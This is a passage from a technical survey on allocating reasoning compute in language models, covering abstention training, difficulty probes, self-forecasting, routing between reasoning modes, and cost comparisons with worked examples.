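On mathematics, BET also raised the accuracy of two older models by 3.2 and 1.7 points while using about half the tokens. The savings came largely where intended. On Omni-Math, BET used 8% as many tokens as the original model on problems that the original never solved, 70% as many on those it sometimes solved, and 44% as many on those it always solved. In the middle group, BET gained a net 48 correct answers. By the end of training, it abstained on only 0.7% of attempts at problems that the original model had solved at least once.

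The accuracy gains need more caution because some of BET's improvement may come from finishing within the token limit. All the models were limited to 16,384 tokens, and the original model averaged 13,800 on AIME 2025, so many of its traces probably ran out before the answer. The limit also affects which problems are labeled "unsolvable", since a problem that needs 25,000 tokens would fail all 16 rollouts and the model would be trained to give up on it.

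Rewarding abstention reduced token use on unsolved problems by much only when the model was also trained on both estimates. Without the abstention reward, the model soon stopped abstaining, and its token use on these problems returned to 99% of the original level. With the reward but without training on one or both estimates, token use was still at least 84% of that level. Removing only the budget estimate raised accuracy on Omni-Math from 55.6% to 56.3%, but more than tripled token use, from 3,800 to 12,100.

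A solvable problem can also have a measured success rate of zero if it gets too few rollouts. On four test sets, 19.3% of the problems with no success in 8 rollouts had at least one by the 16th, but only 0.43% of those still unsolved after 16 had one by the 24th. A problem with a true success rate of 5% has a 44% chance of failing 16 times in a row, and then a one-in-three chance of a success in the next eight. These test sets must therefore contain very few such problems, and a training set with more of them would produce more false zeros.

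Simpler rewards for abstaining can fail completely. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, trained a small network to solve mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a smaller reward for retreating to a safe square. With a smaller reward of 0.3 or more, it soon always retreated. With 0.1, it almost never did. This resembles the collapse into one mode described earlier, and Arora and colleagues avoid it by maximising a different quantity:

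$$(1 - u)\log p_{\text{right}} + u \log(1 - p_{\text{wrong}})$$

The value of abstaining, $u$, lies between 0 and 1. The first term falls without limit as the share of right answers approaches zero, so training keeps encouraging the model to attempt the task. On AIME, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by 3.1 points. The initial success rate was at most 21%, so the model lost at least a seventh of its right answers. This method mainly prevents errors, and it may save fewer tokens than BET because the model can reason at length before it abstains.

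A problem can also be unsolvable because the question is faulty. *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* (2025) trains a model to respond differently to contradictory questions and to questions beyond its ability, which is useful because only the second kind is worth passing to a stronger model. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models wrote longer traces when a question lacked necessary information. Rewarding models for checking efficiently whether information was missing improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened traces by 44%. Such training may teach the model the wrong lesson, however. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) suggests that ordinary training leads a model partly to associate short reasoning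 with successful abstention. Its method requires the model to judge whether a question is answerable, then stop at once if it isn't and keep reasoning if it is.

### When the measured rate is gone or out of date

After training, the model no longer has a measured success rate, because a user sends a new question only once and there is no answer key. The model has to infer the difficulty from the prompt and from its reasoning so far. In *AdaCtrl*, Huang et al. (2026) describe part of their training as calibrating the model's assessment of difficulty. BET outputs this assessment as text, so developers can check it against results, whereas with the adaptive penalty and CODA it shows only in the length of the trace.

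Some of what the model learns carries over to new problems. Xiang and colleagues' trained model used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of test problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times for the original model. The 4,096-token cap exaggerates this difference because it cut off the original model's longest traces. The adjustment can also go too far. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) describes a trained model that skipped necessary steps on easy problems and still wrote too much on hard ones.

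A success rate also goes out of date during training. *DLER* (2025), which trains models with a simple length limit, sampled 16 rollouts per problem. Early on, about half of the problems earned no reward from any rollout, partly because many rollouts exceeded the limit. The share of problems that the model solved in all 16 rollouts rose steadily during training. Judged by early success rates, many problems would therefore have seemed too hard when the model only needed to write less.

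*DAST* is the most exposed to this problem. Shen and colleagues sampled 20 responses per question once, before training, and built all their training pairs from them. If the model later learns to solve a question reliably, the old pairs still assign that question a large budget. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using fixed data may limit performance. The adaptive penalty, CODA and BET avoid this by measuring the success rate again each time they train on a problem. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (Rahman, Karim and colleagues, 2026) updates its rates once per pass through the data.

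Repeated measurement stops when training ends, but the conditions of use can change afterward. With a higher token limit or a tool for running code, BET could solve some of the problems it learned to decline, but it may go on declining them until someone retrains it.

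## Predicting difficulty before the model answers

A router can estimate a question's difficulty in four ways before the model answers. The method that takes the least compute uses surface features of the question, such as its length or vocabulary. Another uses a separate classifier, often a small language model, trained on earlier questions to predict which ones the target model will get right. The router can also prompt the target model to output an estimate of its own chance of success. Finally, a probe can predict that chance from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

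### Scoring a forecast

Most studies score these estimates by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(\hat{p}_{\text{success}} > \hat{p}_{\text{failure}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\hat{p}_{\text{success}} = \hat{p}_{\text{failure}})$$

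Suppose a model solves two tasks with forecasts of 90% and 60%, and fails two with forecasts of 70% and 30%. The solved task has the higher forecast in three of the four pairs of a solved and a failed task, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1.

AUROC depends only on how the forecasts rank the tasks, so halving all four forecasts would leave it at 0.75. It doesn't measure calibration, which is whether tasks with a 70% forecast, for example, succeed about 70% of the time. A router that sends the tenth of questions with the lowest forecasts to reasoning mode needs only a good ranking, but one that weighs the chance of success against the price of tokens also needs calibrated forecasts.

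### Reading success from activations

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on mathematics and programming problems, using three kinds of label. The first was human difficulty, based on the results of secondary school students who sat the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The second was the model's success rate, measured over 5 attempts per problem for gpt-oss-20b and 50 for the small Qwen mathematics models. The third was a yes-or-no label, such as whether the most common of five answers was right.

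For the first two labels, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations:

$$\hat{s} = w \cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the model's activation vector at one layer and one token position, and $w$ is a set of learned weights. For yes-or-no labels, a logistic function turns the sum into a probability. The researchers tried every layer and each of the last few formatting tokens after the question, and kept the combination that worked best on validation problems. They compared the probe with the question's word count, a classifier based on which words appear (TF-IDF), and a small neural network that takes the same activations as input but can learn non-linear patterns.

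The table gives rank correlations on 2,975 AMC problems, where 1 means the same order as the label and 0 means no relation.

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words | Own success rate, probe | Own success rate, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
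| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Question length did much worse, at 0.15 for human difficulty and 0.19 to 0.30 for success rates. The probes predicted human difficulty far better than they predicted the model's own success. Noisy labels explain part of this gap but not all of it. A success rate from five attempts can take only six values, but the probes still reached only 0.64 for the Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem.

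The probe for gpt-oss-20b gives the weaker signal, but it is more useful for a router because it predicted failures better than human difficulty scores did at every effort level. As effort rose, the model wrote longer traces on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Trace length thus tracked human difficulty more closely than the model's risk of failure.

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), an earlier study of 60 models, found the same contrast, with probe predictions correlating at about 0.88 with human difficulty on AMC problems. During reinforcement learning on one small model, the probe for human difficulty improved, while the probe for difficulty derived from models' performance got worse.

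Difficulty can also be an average over many models. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) estimated it from the results of 32 models on 500 problems in each of three fields. This pooled difficulty correlated only moderately with outside measures (0.42 with MATH levels, 0.55 with programming contest ratings and 0.56 with the size of logic puzzles). Surface features such as length and the number of numerals explained just 4% of its variance in programming and 8% in mathematics.

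A model may carry information about difficulty that has little effect on how long it reasons. Gjølbye and colleagues pushed one model's activations along the probe's difficulty direction while it reasoned about programming problems, and the length of its traces changed by no more than 5%. But Lugoloobi and Russell report that pushing models towards "easier" improved accuracy, so the direction may affect only some parts of behaviour.

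### Does more reasoning hide failures?

Lugoloobi and colleagues report that raising gpt-oss-20b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. The non-linear probe's AUROC was 0.76 at high effort. They conclude that extended reasoning preserves the signal but makes it harder for a linear probe to extract.

The two accuracies are for MATH alone, whereas the AUROCs are averages over three test sets. In the separate results for each test set, the probe did not get worse on MATH.

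| Test set | Solved, low → high effort | Linear probe AUROC | Word classifier AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 86.6% → 92.0% | 0.848 → 0.855 | 0.771 → 0.783 |
| GSM8K | 90.0% → 94.4% | 0.767 → 0.680 | 0.670 → 0.627 |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% → 93.3% | 0.731 → 0.375 | 0.602 → 0.339 |
| Average of these three | | 0.78 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.58 |
| AMC | 60.3% → 83.7% | 0.793 → 0.691 | 0.692 → 0.625 |

About four fifths of the drop in the average comes from AIME 2025, which has 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so the AUROC depends on how the two failures are ranked, and moving one of them could change it by up to 0.5. The non-linear probe's recovery comes from the same two failures. That probe scored 0.858 on AIME but did worse than the linear one on MATH (0.823) and GSM8K (0.610).

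AMC offers better evidence of a real decline because nearly 500 of its test problems remained unsolved at high effort. But the probe trained on only 640 AMC problems. If the model failed those at the same rate as the test problems, the number of training failures fell from about 250 to about 100. On MATH, with 6,000 training problems, it fell from about 800 to 480, and AUROC held steady. This pattern fits the rival explanation that the probe gets worse because few failures remain to learn from. The word classifier's decline on AMC also fits this explanation, and it can't come from a change in the activations because the classifier never uses them.

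The scarcity of one outcome doesn't fully explain the differences in probe scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and gpt-oss-20b at medium effort both solved 91.4% of MATH, so they had equally few failures, yet their probes scored about 0.74 and 0.84. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B solved only 14% of the problems, and its probe scored 0.91. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b failed 23% of them, a more even split, but its probe scored 0.71. The word classifier also scored lower on gpt-oss-20b, at 0.66 compared with 0.86 on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. A weak model probably solves the problems that look easy and fails the rest, while a strong model's failures have less in common on the surface.

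Long reasoning may also make failure inherently harder to predict, because an estimate fixed at the start can't account for later mistakes. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that activations generally hold little information about later steps, except on highly regular tasks. Training probes on equal numbers of failures at every effort level would separate this effect from that of having few failures to train on. So far, there is suggestive evidence on AMC, and none on MATH, that stronger reasoning makes failure harder to predict.

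### Asking the model for a forecast

Asking a model to forecast its own success requires no training and no access to activations. But a reasoning model can solve the whole task in a hidden trace before it gives a number, so Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, set the reasoning budget to zero when they asked models to forecast success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were not generally better at ranking, except within the Claude family.

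A second experiment showed that overconfidence reduces profits. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure, and chose tasks so that the model could solve about half. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that accepted only the contracts it could complete would earn about 50 cents per contract offered. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every contract and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and began accepting only about half, which raised its profits even though it got no better at telling good contracts from bad ones. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so the main problem was the forecasts.

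More capable models and longer tasks have not removed the problem. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) let models read the code for 100 large software tasks, but not run or change it, before forecasting whether they would succeed. AUROC was 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.53 for Gemini 3 Pro. With so few tasks, none of these is clearly better than chance. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, but it succeeded on only 22% of tasks. In Barkan and colleagues' tests on a similar set of tasks, reasoning models forecast no better than non-reasoning ones.

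Inaccurate probability estimates can still rank problems usefully. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. On the 87 that remained after checking, its average forecast was 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.714 for predicting which conjectures it would settle. It settled four of the 17 with forecasts of at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. Nine successes are too few to measure the ranking precisely, but trying the conjectures with the highest forecasts first would have saved a lot of computing time.

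If a model is always overconfident by a similar amount, a developer can restore calibration by fitting a correction to its past results, though this doesn't improve the ranking. The correction may not hold on harder tasks. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tested 12 models and found that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from −3 to 41 percentage points on standard tasks and from 20 to 63 on hard ones. The gap also depended on how the question was worded. On standard tasks, GPT overestimated its success by 11 points when asked about its confidence and by less than 1 point when asked about its ability. Further training with reinforcement learning may also worsen calibration, according to *Position* (2026).

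### Routing by predicted success

Lugoloobi and colleagues turned their probes into a router that applies the penalty rule from the allocation problem to predicted values. For each question, it picks the option $i$ with the highest value of

$$\hat{p}_i - \lambda \hat{c}_i$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the predicted chance of success and $\hat{c}_i$ is the option's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five options were effort levels of gpt-oss-20b, so the rule also chooses how long to reason. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, low effort costs 0.1 and high effort costs 1. A question whose chance rises from 40% to 80% gets high effort, because 0.60 beats 0.38. One that rises from 2% to 4% gets low effort. This works only if the probes estimate both chances well.

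The table shows results on MATH, with five attempts per problem and a majority vote.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, always low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
| gpt-oss-20b, always medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| gpt-oss-20b, always high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Random choice among five options | 88.9% | $15.43 |
| Probe router, $\lambda$ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Probe router, $\lambda$ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
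| Oracle | 95.7% | $6.37 |

The router matched high effort at about 70% lower cost, but using medium effort for every problem saved about as much and lost only 0.6 points. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, the router cost 12% less than that simpler policy and scored 0.3 points higher. On AIME 2025, it matched high effort at about a third lower cost, though that figure comes from only 30 problems. On GSM8K, it did no better than always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was slightly cheaper.

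Zhao, Kapusuzoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Reasoning Efficiency through Prompt Difficulty Prediction*, built two routers from the activations of s1.1-32B, a reasoning model. The first, trained on the five difficulty levels of MATH, sends a problem to the larger of two models if its predicted level exceeds a threshold. The second predicts how likely each of several models is to answer correctly and picks the smallest one whose chance is high enough. This second router matched the accuracy of s1.1-32B with about two thirds of the compute. Both routers beat random assignment, but that is a weak baseline, because in the MATH results above random choice was less accurate than medium effort and used more compute.

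These routers treat each option as having a fixed cost, although a reasoning model's output can be many times longer on one question than on another. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) also predicts length. A small model, Qwen3-4B, processes the prompt without generating any text, and linear probes on its activations estimate the chance of success and the number of output tokens for each of five options. On eight of nine test sets, this reduced cost by 9% to 33% at equal accuracy, compared with a router that used each option's median length to estimate its cost. Knowing the true lengths would have reduced cost by 29% to 61% on those eight.

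Success and length need separate predictions because they aren't always strongly correlated. On mathematics and programming sets, the share of other models that solved a problem explained between a third and a half of the variation in length, and a length estimate based on predicted success usually worked nearly as well as the length probe. On general-knowledge questions and mixed reasoning tasks, that share explained less than a fifth of the variation. These questions can be hard because the model lacks a fact, which a longer trace won't supply. On the knowledge questions of MMLU-Pro, the length probe saved 18% more than the estimate based on predicted success.

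Milios and Pal also compared the probes with separate classifiers. A text-embedding model the same size as Qwen3-4B predicted success less well than the probes on all five sets they tried. A linear probe on a small model's activations predicted length better than a copy of that model fully fine-tuned for the task. Text alone was enough to predict length on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where each of the 23 tasks has a fixed format that largely reveals it. Processing the prompt took 19 to 28 milliseconds on one high-end chip. Scouts larger than about 2 billion parameters brought no further savings.

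A small outside model can predict another model's success, which suggests that much of the signal is about the question rather than the answering model's self-knowledge. This also makes routing possible for closed models, whose activations customers can't see. *LLM Router* (2026) uses an open model's activations for this purpose. But a probe is not always better than reading the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested activations from shortly after reasoning began and found that they did not beat every classifier of the visible words.

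### New subjects and open-ended tasks

A probe can learn patterns specific to one test set instead of general signs that a model will answer correctly. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this within mathematics. For gpt-oss-20b at high effort, a probe trained on MATH scored 0.692 on GSM8K, about as well as a probe trained on GSM8K itself (0.686). The GSM8K probe scored only 0.656 on MATH, far below the MATH probe's 0.860. The wider range of difficulty in MATH may explain the difference. The study did not test whether probes trained on mathematics also work on programming.

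Milios and Pal evaluated their whole router on new test sets after training it only on other sets from the same broad field. The table shows its savings over median pricing on each set.

| New test set | Trained on that set | Trained on others |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| APPS (programming) | 16.8% | 31.5% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 23.4% | 26.6% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 14.9% | 14.3% |
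| SuperGPQA (knowledge) | 33.0% | 22.5% |
| Omni-MATH (mathematics) | 17.8% | 4.0% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (mixed reasoning) | 23.5% | −3.4% |

The router kept most of its value on four sets, lost about a third on SuperGPQA and was nearly useless on the last two. The Omni-MATH result is concerning because the training sets included other competition mathematics. However, a little data from the target set helps. Length probes trained on 20 problems from a set kept between half and four fifths of their full savings on the five sets tested.

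Whether a probe transfers also depends on the model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), correctness probes for a Llama model kept 81% of their advantage over a constant guess when moved between datasets, while probes for Gemma and Qwen models did worse than the constant guess on average. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) studied the easier problem of judging answers already written, but its main probe still lost between 0.04 and 0.27 AUROC in all six transfers between datasets. The number format and token limit also changed with the dataset, so the new questions may have caused only part of that loss.

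Open-ended tasks pose a more basic problem for success probes because an essay or a piece of advice has no checkable result, and two readers may disagree about whether it succeeded. All the probes used for routing above learned from tasks with such a result, such as a number, a multiple-choice option or a program that passes its tests. *PreMaQ* (2026) goes partway towards open-ended tasks by using prompt activations to predict how maintainable a model's code will be, which is a matter of degree that passing tests doesn't settle. For writing or advice, a developer would first have to collect quality ratings from people or another model, and the probe would learn the raters' biases along with their judgement.

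## Gains over a fixed budget and the cost of misjudging

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, made an early attempt to measure the gain from judging difficulty. They tested PaLM 2-S*, a conventional Google model, on 500 MATH problems and measured compute by the number of answers sampled. They sampled 2,048 answers to each problem and sorted the problems into five equal groups by success rate. For each group, they picked the method that worked best on half the problems with a given number of samples, then tested it on the other half. Every problem got the same number of samples, so difficulty determined only how the model used them. For example, revising one answer repeatedly worked best on easy problems, while mixing revisions with fresh attempts worked best on hard ones.

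The baseline was best-of-N, which samples N separate answers and picks the one a trained scoring model rates highest. When the method was matched to problem difficulty, revision with 64 samples beat best-of-N with 256, and guided search with 16 samples nearly matched best-of-N with 64. On the hardest fifth of the problems, no search method made much progress.

A live service has no answer key, so Snell and colleagues repeated the test using the scoring model's average rating of the same 2,048 answers. The results were about the same, though the search lost some of its advantage at larger budgets. But neither version of the test includes the 2,048 samples in the budget. With them, a 64-sample run becomes a 2,112-sample run, over eight times as large as the 256-sample run it outperformed. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the omission and suggest reusing the samples in the search, which would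 help only if the service were going to draw that many anyway.

### Counting the cost of the estimate

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, replayed stored answers from small, mostly older open models, with an average of 16 attempts per problem and a checker that recognises right answers. The baseline was round-robin, which attempts each unsolved problem in turn. When Bae used 16 answers from a smaller model to estimate difficulty and deducted the compute they used from the budget, the share of problems solved was 1.7 to 4.2 percentage points lower than with round-robin. The smaller model failed nearly all the hard problems, so its answers barely separated the solvable ones from the hopeless ones.

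Estimating difficulty from the text of a problem took much less computation, but the estimates were often too inaccurate. Gemini and Claude rated the difficulty of 128 MATH problems, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.81 with the success rates of Llama-3-70B, but only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the much weaker Pythia models. Bae also added noise to a good estimate to see when it stopped helping. It stopped helping at a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.4 with one allocation rule, and at about 0.55 with another rule on one set of problems. The probes described earlier reached 0.40 to 0.64 on contest problems, so some of them would be close to the point where estimates stop helping.

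Only the estimate based on a related model's past results on the same problems clearly helped. It raised the share of problems Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27%. Developers have such results for test sets and training problems that they run repeatedly, but not for a new question from a user.

New questions need an estimate that takes less compute. Processing the prompt in Milios and Pal's router cost between 2% and 30% of the money the router saved. Zhai and colleagues do most of the computation for their estimates during training, when they run each question 8 to 16 times at each budget to measure accuracy. Their predictor then needs only 16 features, such as the word count, and at most one model call that uses little compute. *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute* (2025) updates its difficulty estimates from its attempts at the questions, without a separate estimation stage.

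### How accuracy changes with more tokens

The possible gain from estimating difficulty depends on how accuracy responds to extra tokens. On MATH-500, *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) reports that raising the cap from 4,096 to 6,144 tokens added 9.0 percentage points of accuracy, and raising it to 8,192 added another 8.0. Average use rose by 447 tokens in the first step and 365 in the second, because many responses finished below the caps. Both steps gained at least 20 points per thousand additional tokens used, so accuracy had not begun to level off.

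Accuracy levels off once the budget is large enough for nearly all responses to finish, and that budget differs between models. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models on mathematics and found that average use ranged from 4,844 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash to 18,099 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. It calculated accuracy at budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens by taking responses written without a tight limit and marking every response longer than the budget as wrong. Accuracy calculated this way cannot fall as the budget grows, because a larger budget can only add right answers.

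Lin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Plan and Budget*, assume diminishing returns from the first token. They model the uncertainty that remains about one step of a problem after $b$ tokens as $c/b^{\beta}$, with $\beta$ at least 1. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the tokens halves the uncertainty. Wan and colleagues found a threshold below which tokens bring almost no gain, but this formula has no such threshold.

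Detecting whether longer reasoning lowers accuracy requires varying how long a model reasons. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, designed tasks on which longer reasoning might lead to more errors. In one, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with its longest traces. When the distraction was Python code, more reasoning lowered Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% but raised that of OpenAI's o3. On GSM8K and three other standard arithmetic sets, models stayed accurate as they reasoned for longer.

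Gema and colleagues tested the effect of length by requesting different budgets and by comparing the shorter and longer responses among five sampled per question. The second method produced the largest drop in accuracy, from 70% to 30% for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractions, but it is weaker evidence. A response may be long because the model had already gone wrong, in which case stopping it earlier would not have helped. On logic puzzles, o3-mini's accuracy rose with the requested budget, but its longer responses were less accurate than its shorter ones.

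Repeated revision carries a similar risk. Snell and colleagues found that their model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones when revising them, so they chose the final answer from all the versions by voting or by the scoring model's ratings.

### Comparing methods at equal cost

An adaptive method can look good only because the baseline is bad. *DART* (2026), which uses short drafts in direct mode to decide whether a question needs reasoning, warns against comparing a router with a reasoning mode that runs out of tokens before it answers. *Think Again or Think Longer?* recommends a well-chosen fixed budget as the baseline, because raising the cap alone increased accuracy by 17 points.

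A random mix is another useful baseline. It assigns questions to the options at random, in proportions set so that the total cost or accuracy matches the router's. At equal accuracy, Milios and Pal's router cost 14.9% to 46.6% less than such a mix on six of nine test sets and did not cost less on the other three.

A router should also be compared with always using the best single model. Let $G$ be the accuracy an oracle gains over that model, and $R$ the accuracy the router loses relative to the oracle by choosing the wrong model. According to *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), the router is more accurate than the best single model only if $R < G$. If one model is best on every kind of question, $G$ is zero and no router can be more accurate, though one could still be cheaper.

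Even an oracle may gain little if the budget is too tight. In an experiment on GSM8K by Nie and colleagues, an oracle that gave each problem the smallest budget that solved it raised accuracy by only 3.0 points over a fixed cap of 512 tokens, because 31.8% of the problems were unsolved at every budget they tried. The oracle averaged 401 tokens, 21.7% fewer than the full 512, but reasoning mode in their main test averaged only 460 tokens under that cap.

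Waiting times can also differ when token counts are equal. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that one long trace used tokens more efficiently than a vote among several parallel answers, but the vote could reach the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

OptimalThinkingBench takes a different approach and combines overthinking and underthinking in one score. On an easy question, a response with $n$ reasoning tokens earns

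$$c \times \max\left(1 - \frac{n}{1{,}000},\ 0\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer after 250 tokens earns 0.75, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing. On hard tasks only accuracy counts. If $E$ and $H$ are the average scores on the easy and hard halves, the overall score is $2EH/(E+H)$, which stays close to the lower of the two. The table gives Aggarwal and colleagues' averages for the Qwen3 models.

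| Method | Easy half | Hard half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always direct mode | 94.5 | 13.7 | 23.7 |
| Always reasoning mode | 17.1 | 45.9 | 24.3 |
| Router | 55.2 | 41.7 | 46.9 |
| Oracle | 94.5 | 45.9 | 61.2 |

The router, a model prompted to label each question simple or complex, nearly doubled the score of either mode alone. It still mislabeled questions in both directions, averaging 876 reasoning tokens on the easy ones and losing 4.2 points on the hard ones.

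Real traffic is probably harder to sort. Aggarwal and colleagues kept a general easy question only if Llama-4-Maverick, which wrote it, answered it correctly in all eight attempts. They kept a type of reasoning task only if a small model in reasoning mode beat a much larger one in direct mode by more than 10 points. These filters exclude many questions in between, where the choice of mode is least clear.

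The score also doesn't count the tokens used on hard tasks, so it doesn't compare methods at equal token use. Training Qwen3-8B with L1 cut its token use on the hard half by 65%, but the score didn't count this saving, and accuracy there fell from 47.7% to 34.6%. Of the six combinations of model and token-saving method tested, all but one, which used AdaptThink, lowered accuracy on the hard half.

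### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a service receives 700 easy questions and 300 hard ones. Direct mode uses 200 tokens per question and solves only the easy ones. Reasoning mode uses 4,000 and solves both kinds. A judge picks the mode for each question in advance, while the direct-first method tries every question in direct mode and retries the failures in reasoning mode.

| Method | Tokens | Right answers |
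|---|---|---|
| Always direct | 200,000 | 700 |
| Always reasoning | 4,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Perfect judge | 1,340,000 | 1,000 |
| Judge wrong on 10% of each kind | 1,492,000 | 970 |
| Random mix, 34% in reasoning mode | 1,492,000 | 802 |
| Direct first, with a perfect answer check | 1,400,000 | 1,000 |

The imperfect judge sends 70 easy questions to reasoning mode, which wastes 266,000 tokens. It also sends 30 hard questions to direct mode, which saves 114,000 tokens but gets all 30 wrong. The imperfect judge still does far better than the random mix that uses the same number of tokens.

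Trying direct mode first uses 60,000 more tokens than the perfect judge, because of the 300 failed attempts, and 92,000 fewer than the imperfect judge. A judge could match that token use only by misjudging no more than about 4% of each kind of question, and it would still lose about 12 answers.

These savings depend heavily on the mix of questions. If 95% were easy, a perfect judge would use about a tenth as many tokens as a model that always reasons, but if only 10% were easy, it would save less than 10% of them. *Learning When to Think* (2026) shows the same effect with a real router, which shortened responses by a factor of 4.2 on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH-500 and 1.1 on AIME.

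A single efficiency score can hide a loss of accuracy. Lin and colleagues propose $A^2/T$, where $A$ is accuracy and $T$ is the average number of tokens. In the example, always using direct mode scores $0.7^2/200 = 0.00245$, and the perfect judge scores $1/1{,}340 = 0.00075$. Direct mode's score is more than three times as high, although it gets 300 questions wrong.

The ratio between the two modes' costs matters too. The next table keeps direct mode at 200 tokens and varies the length of reasoning.

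| Reasoning tokens per question | Always reasoning | Judge wrong on 10% | Direct first, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400,000 | 268,000 | 320,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 472,000 | 500,000 |
| 4,000 | 4,000,000 | 1,492,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 20,000 | 20,000,000 | 6,932,000 | 6,200,000 |

Direct first uses fewer tokens than this judge only when reasoning takes more than 8.5 times as many tokens as a direct answer. Real ratios are often lower. On the hard half of OptimalThinkingBench, the Qwen3 models averaged 3,545 tokens in direct mode and 24,074 in reasoning mode, a ratio of about 7. At that ratio, the judge would use slightly fewer tokens than direct first but would still lose 30 answers.

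### Errors in the answer check

Direct first has no advantage if the answer check is as unreliable as the judge. With reasoning back at 4,000 tokens, the results are:

| Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Tokens | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1,400,000 | 0 |
| 0% | 10% | 1,680,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 0% | 1,280,000 | 30 |
| 10% | 10% | 1,560,000 | 30 |

In the last row, direct first loses as many answers as the imperfect judge and uses 68,000 more tokens. Trying direct mode first is therefore worthwhile only if its failures are easier to detect from the answer than to predict from the question. The check must also use few tokens. At 200 tokens per answer, even a perfect check would bring the total to 1,600,000. A careless check can look efficient because accepting wrong answers lowers the token count.

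Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, give a general formula for the error rate of such a cascade. Let $e_s$ and $e_b$ be the error rates of the cheap and costly options, and $p$ the share of questions passed on. Let $D$ be 1 when the cascade passes a question on and 0 otherwise, and let $W_s$ and $W_b$ be 1 when the cheap and costly options are wrong. Then

$$e = (1-p)\,e_s + p\,e_b + \text{Cov}(D, W_b) - \text{Cov}(D, W_s)$$

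The first two terms give the error rate of a random mix. The last covariance measures how well the check detects the lower-compute option's mistakes. In the last row of the table, $p$ is 0.34, $e_s$ is 0.3 and $e_b$ is 0, so a random mix would be wrong 19.8% of the time. The covariance is $0.27 - 0.34 \times 0.3 = 0.168$, and subtracting it leaves an error rate of 3%.

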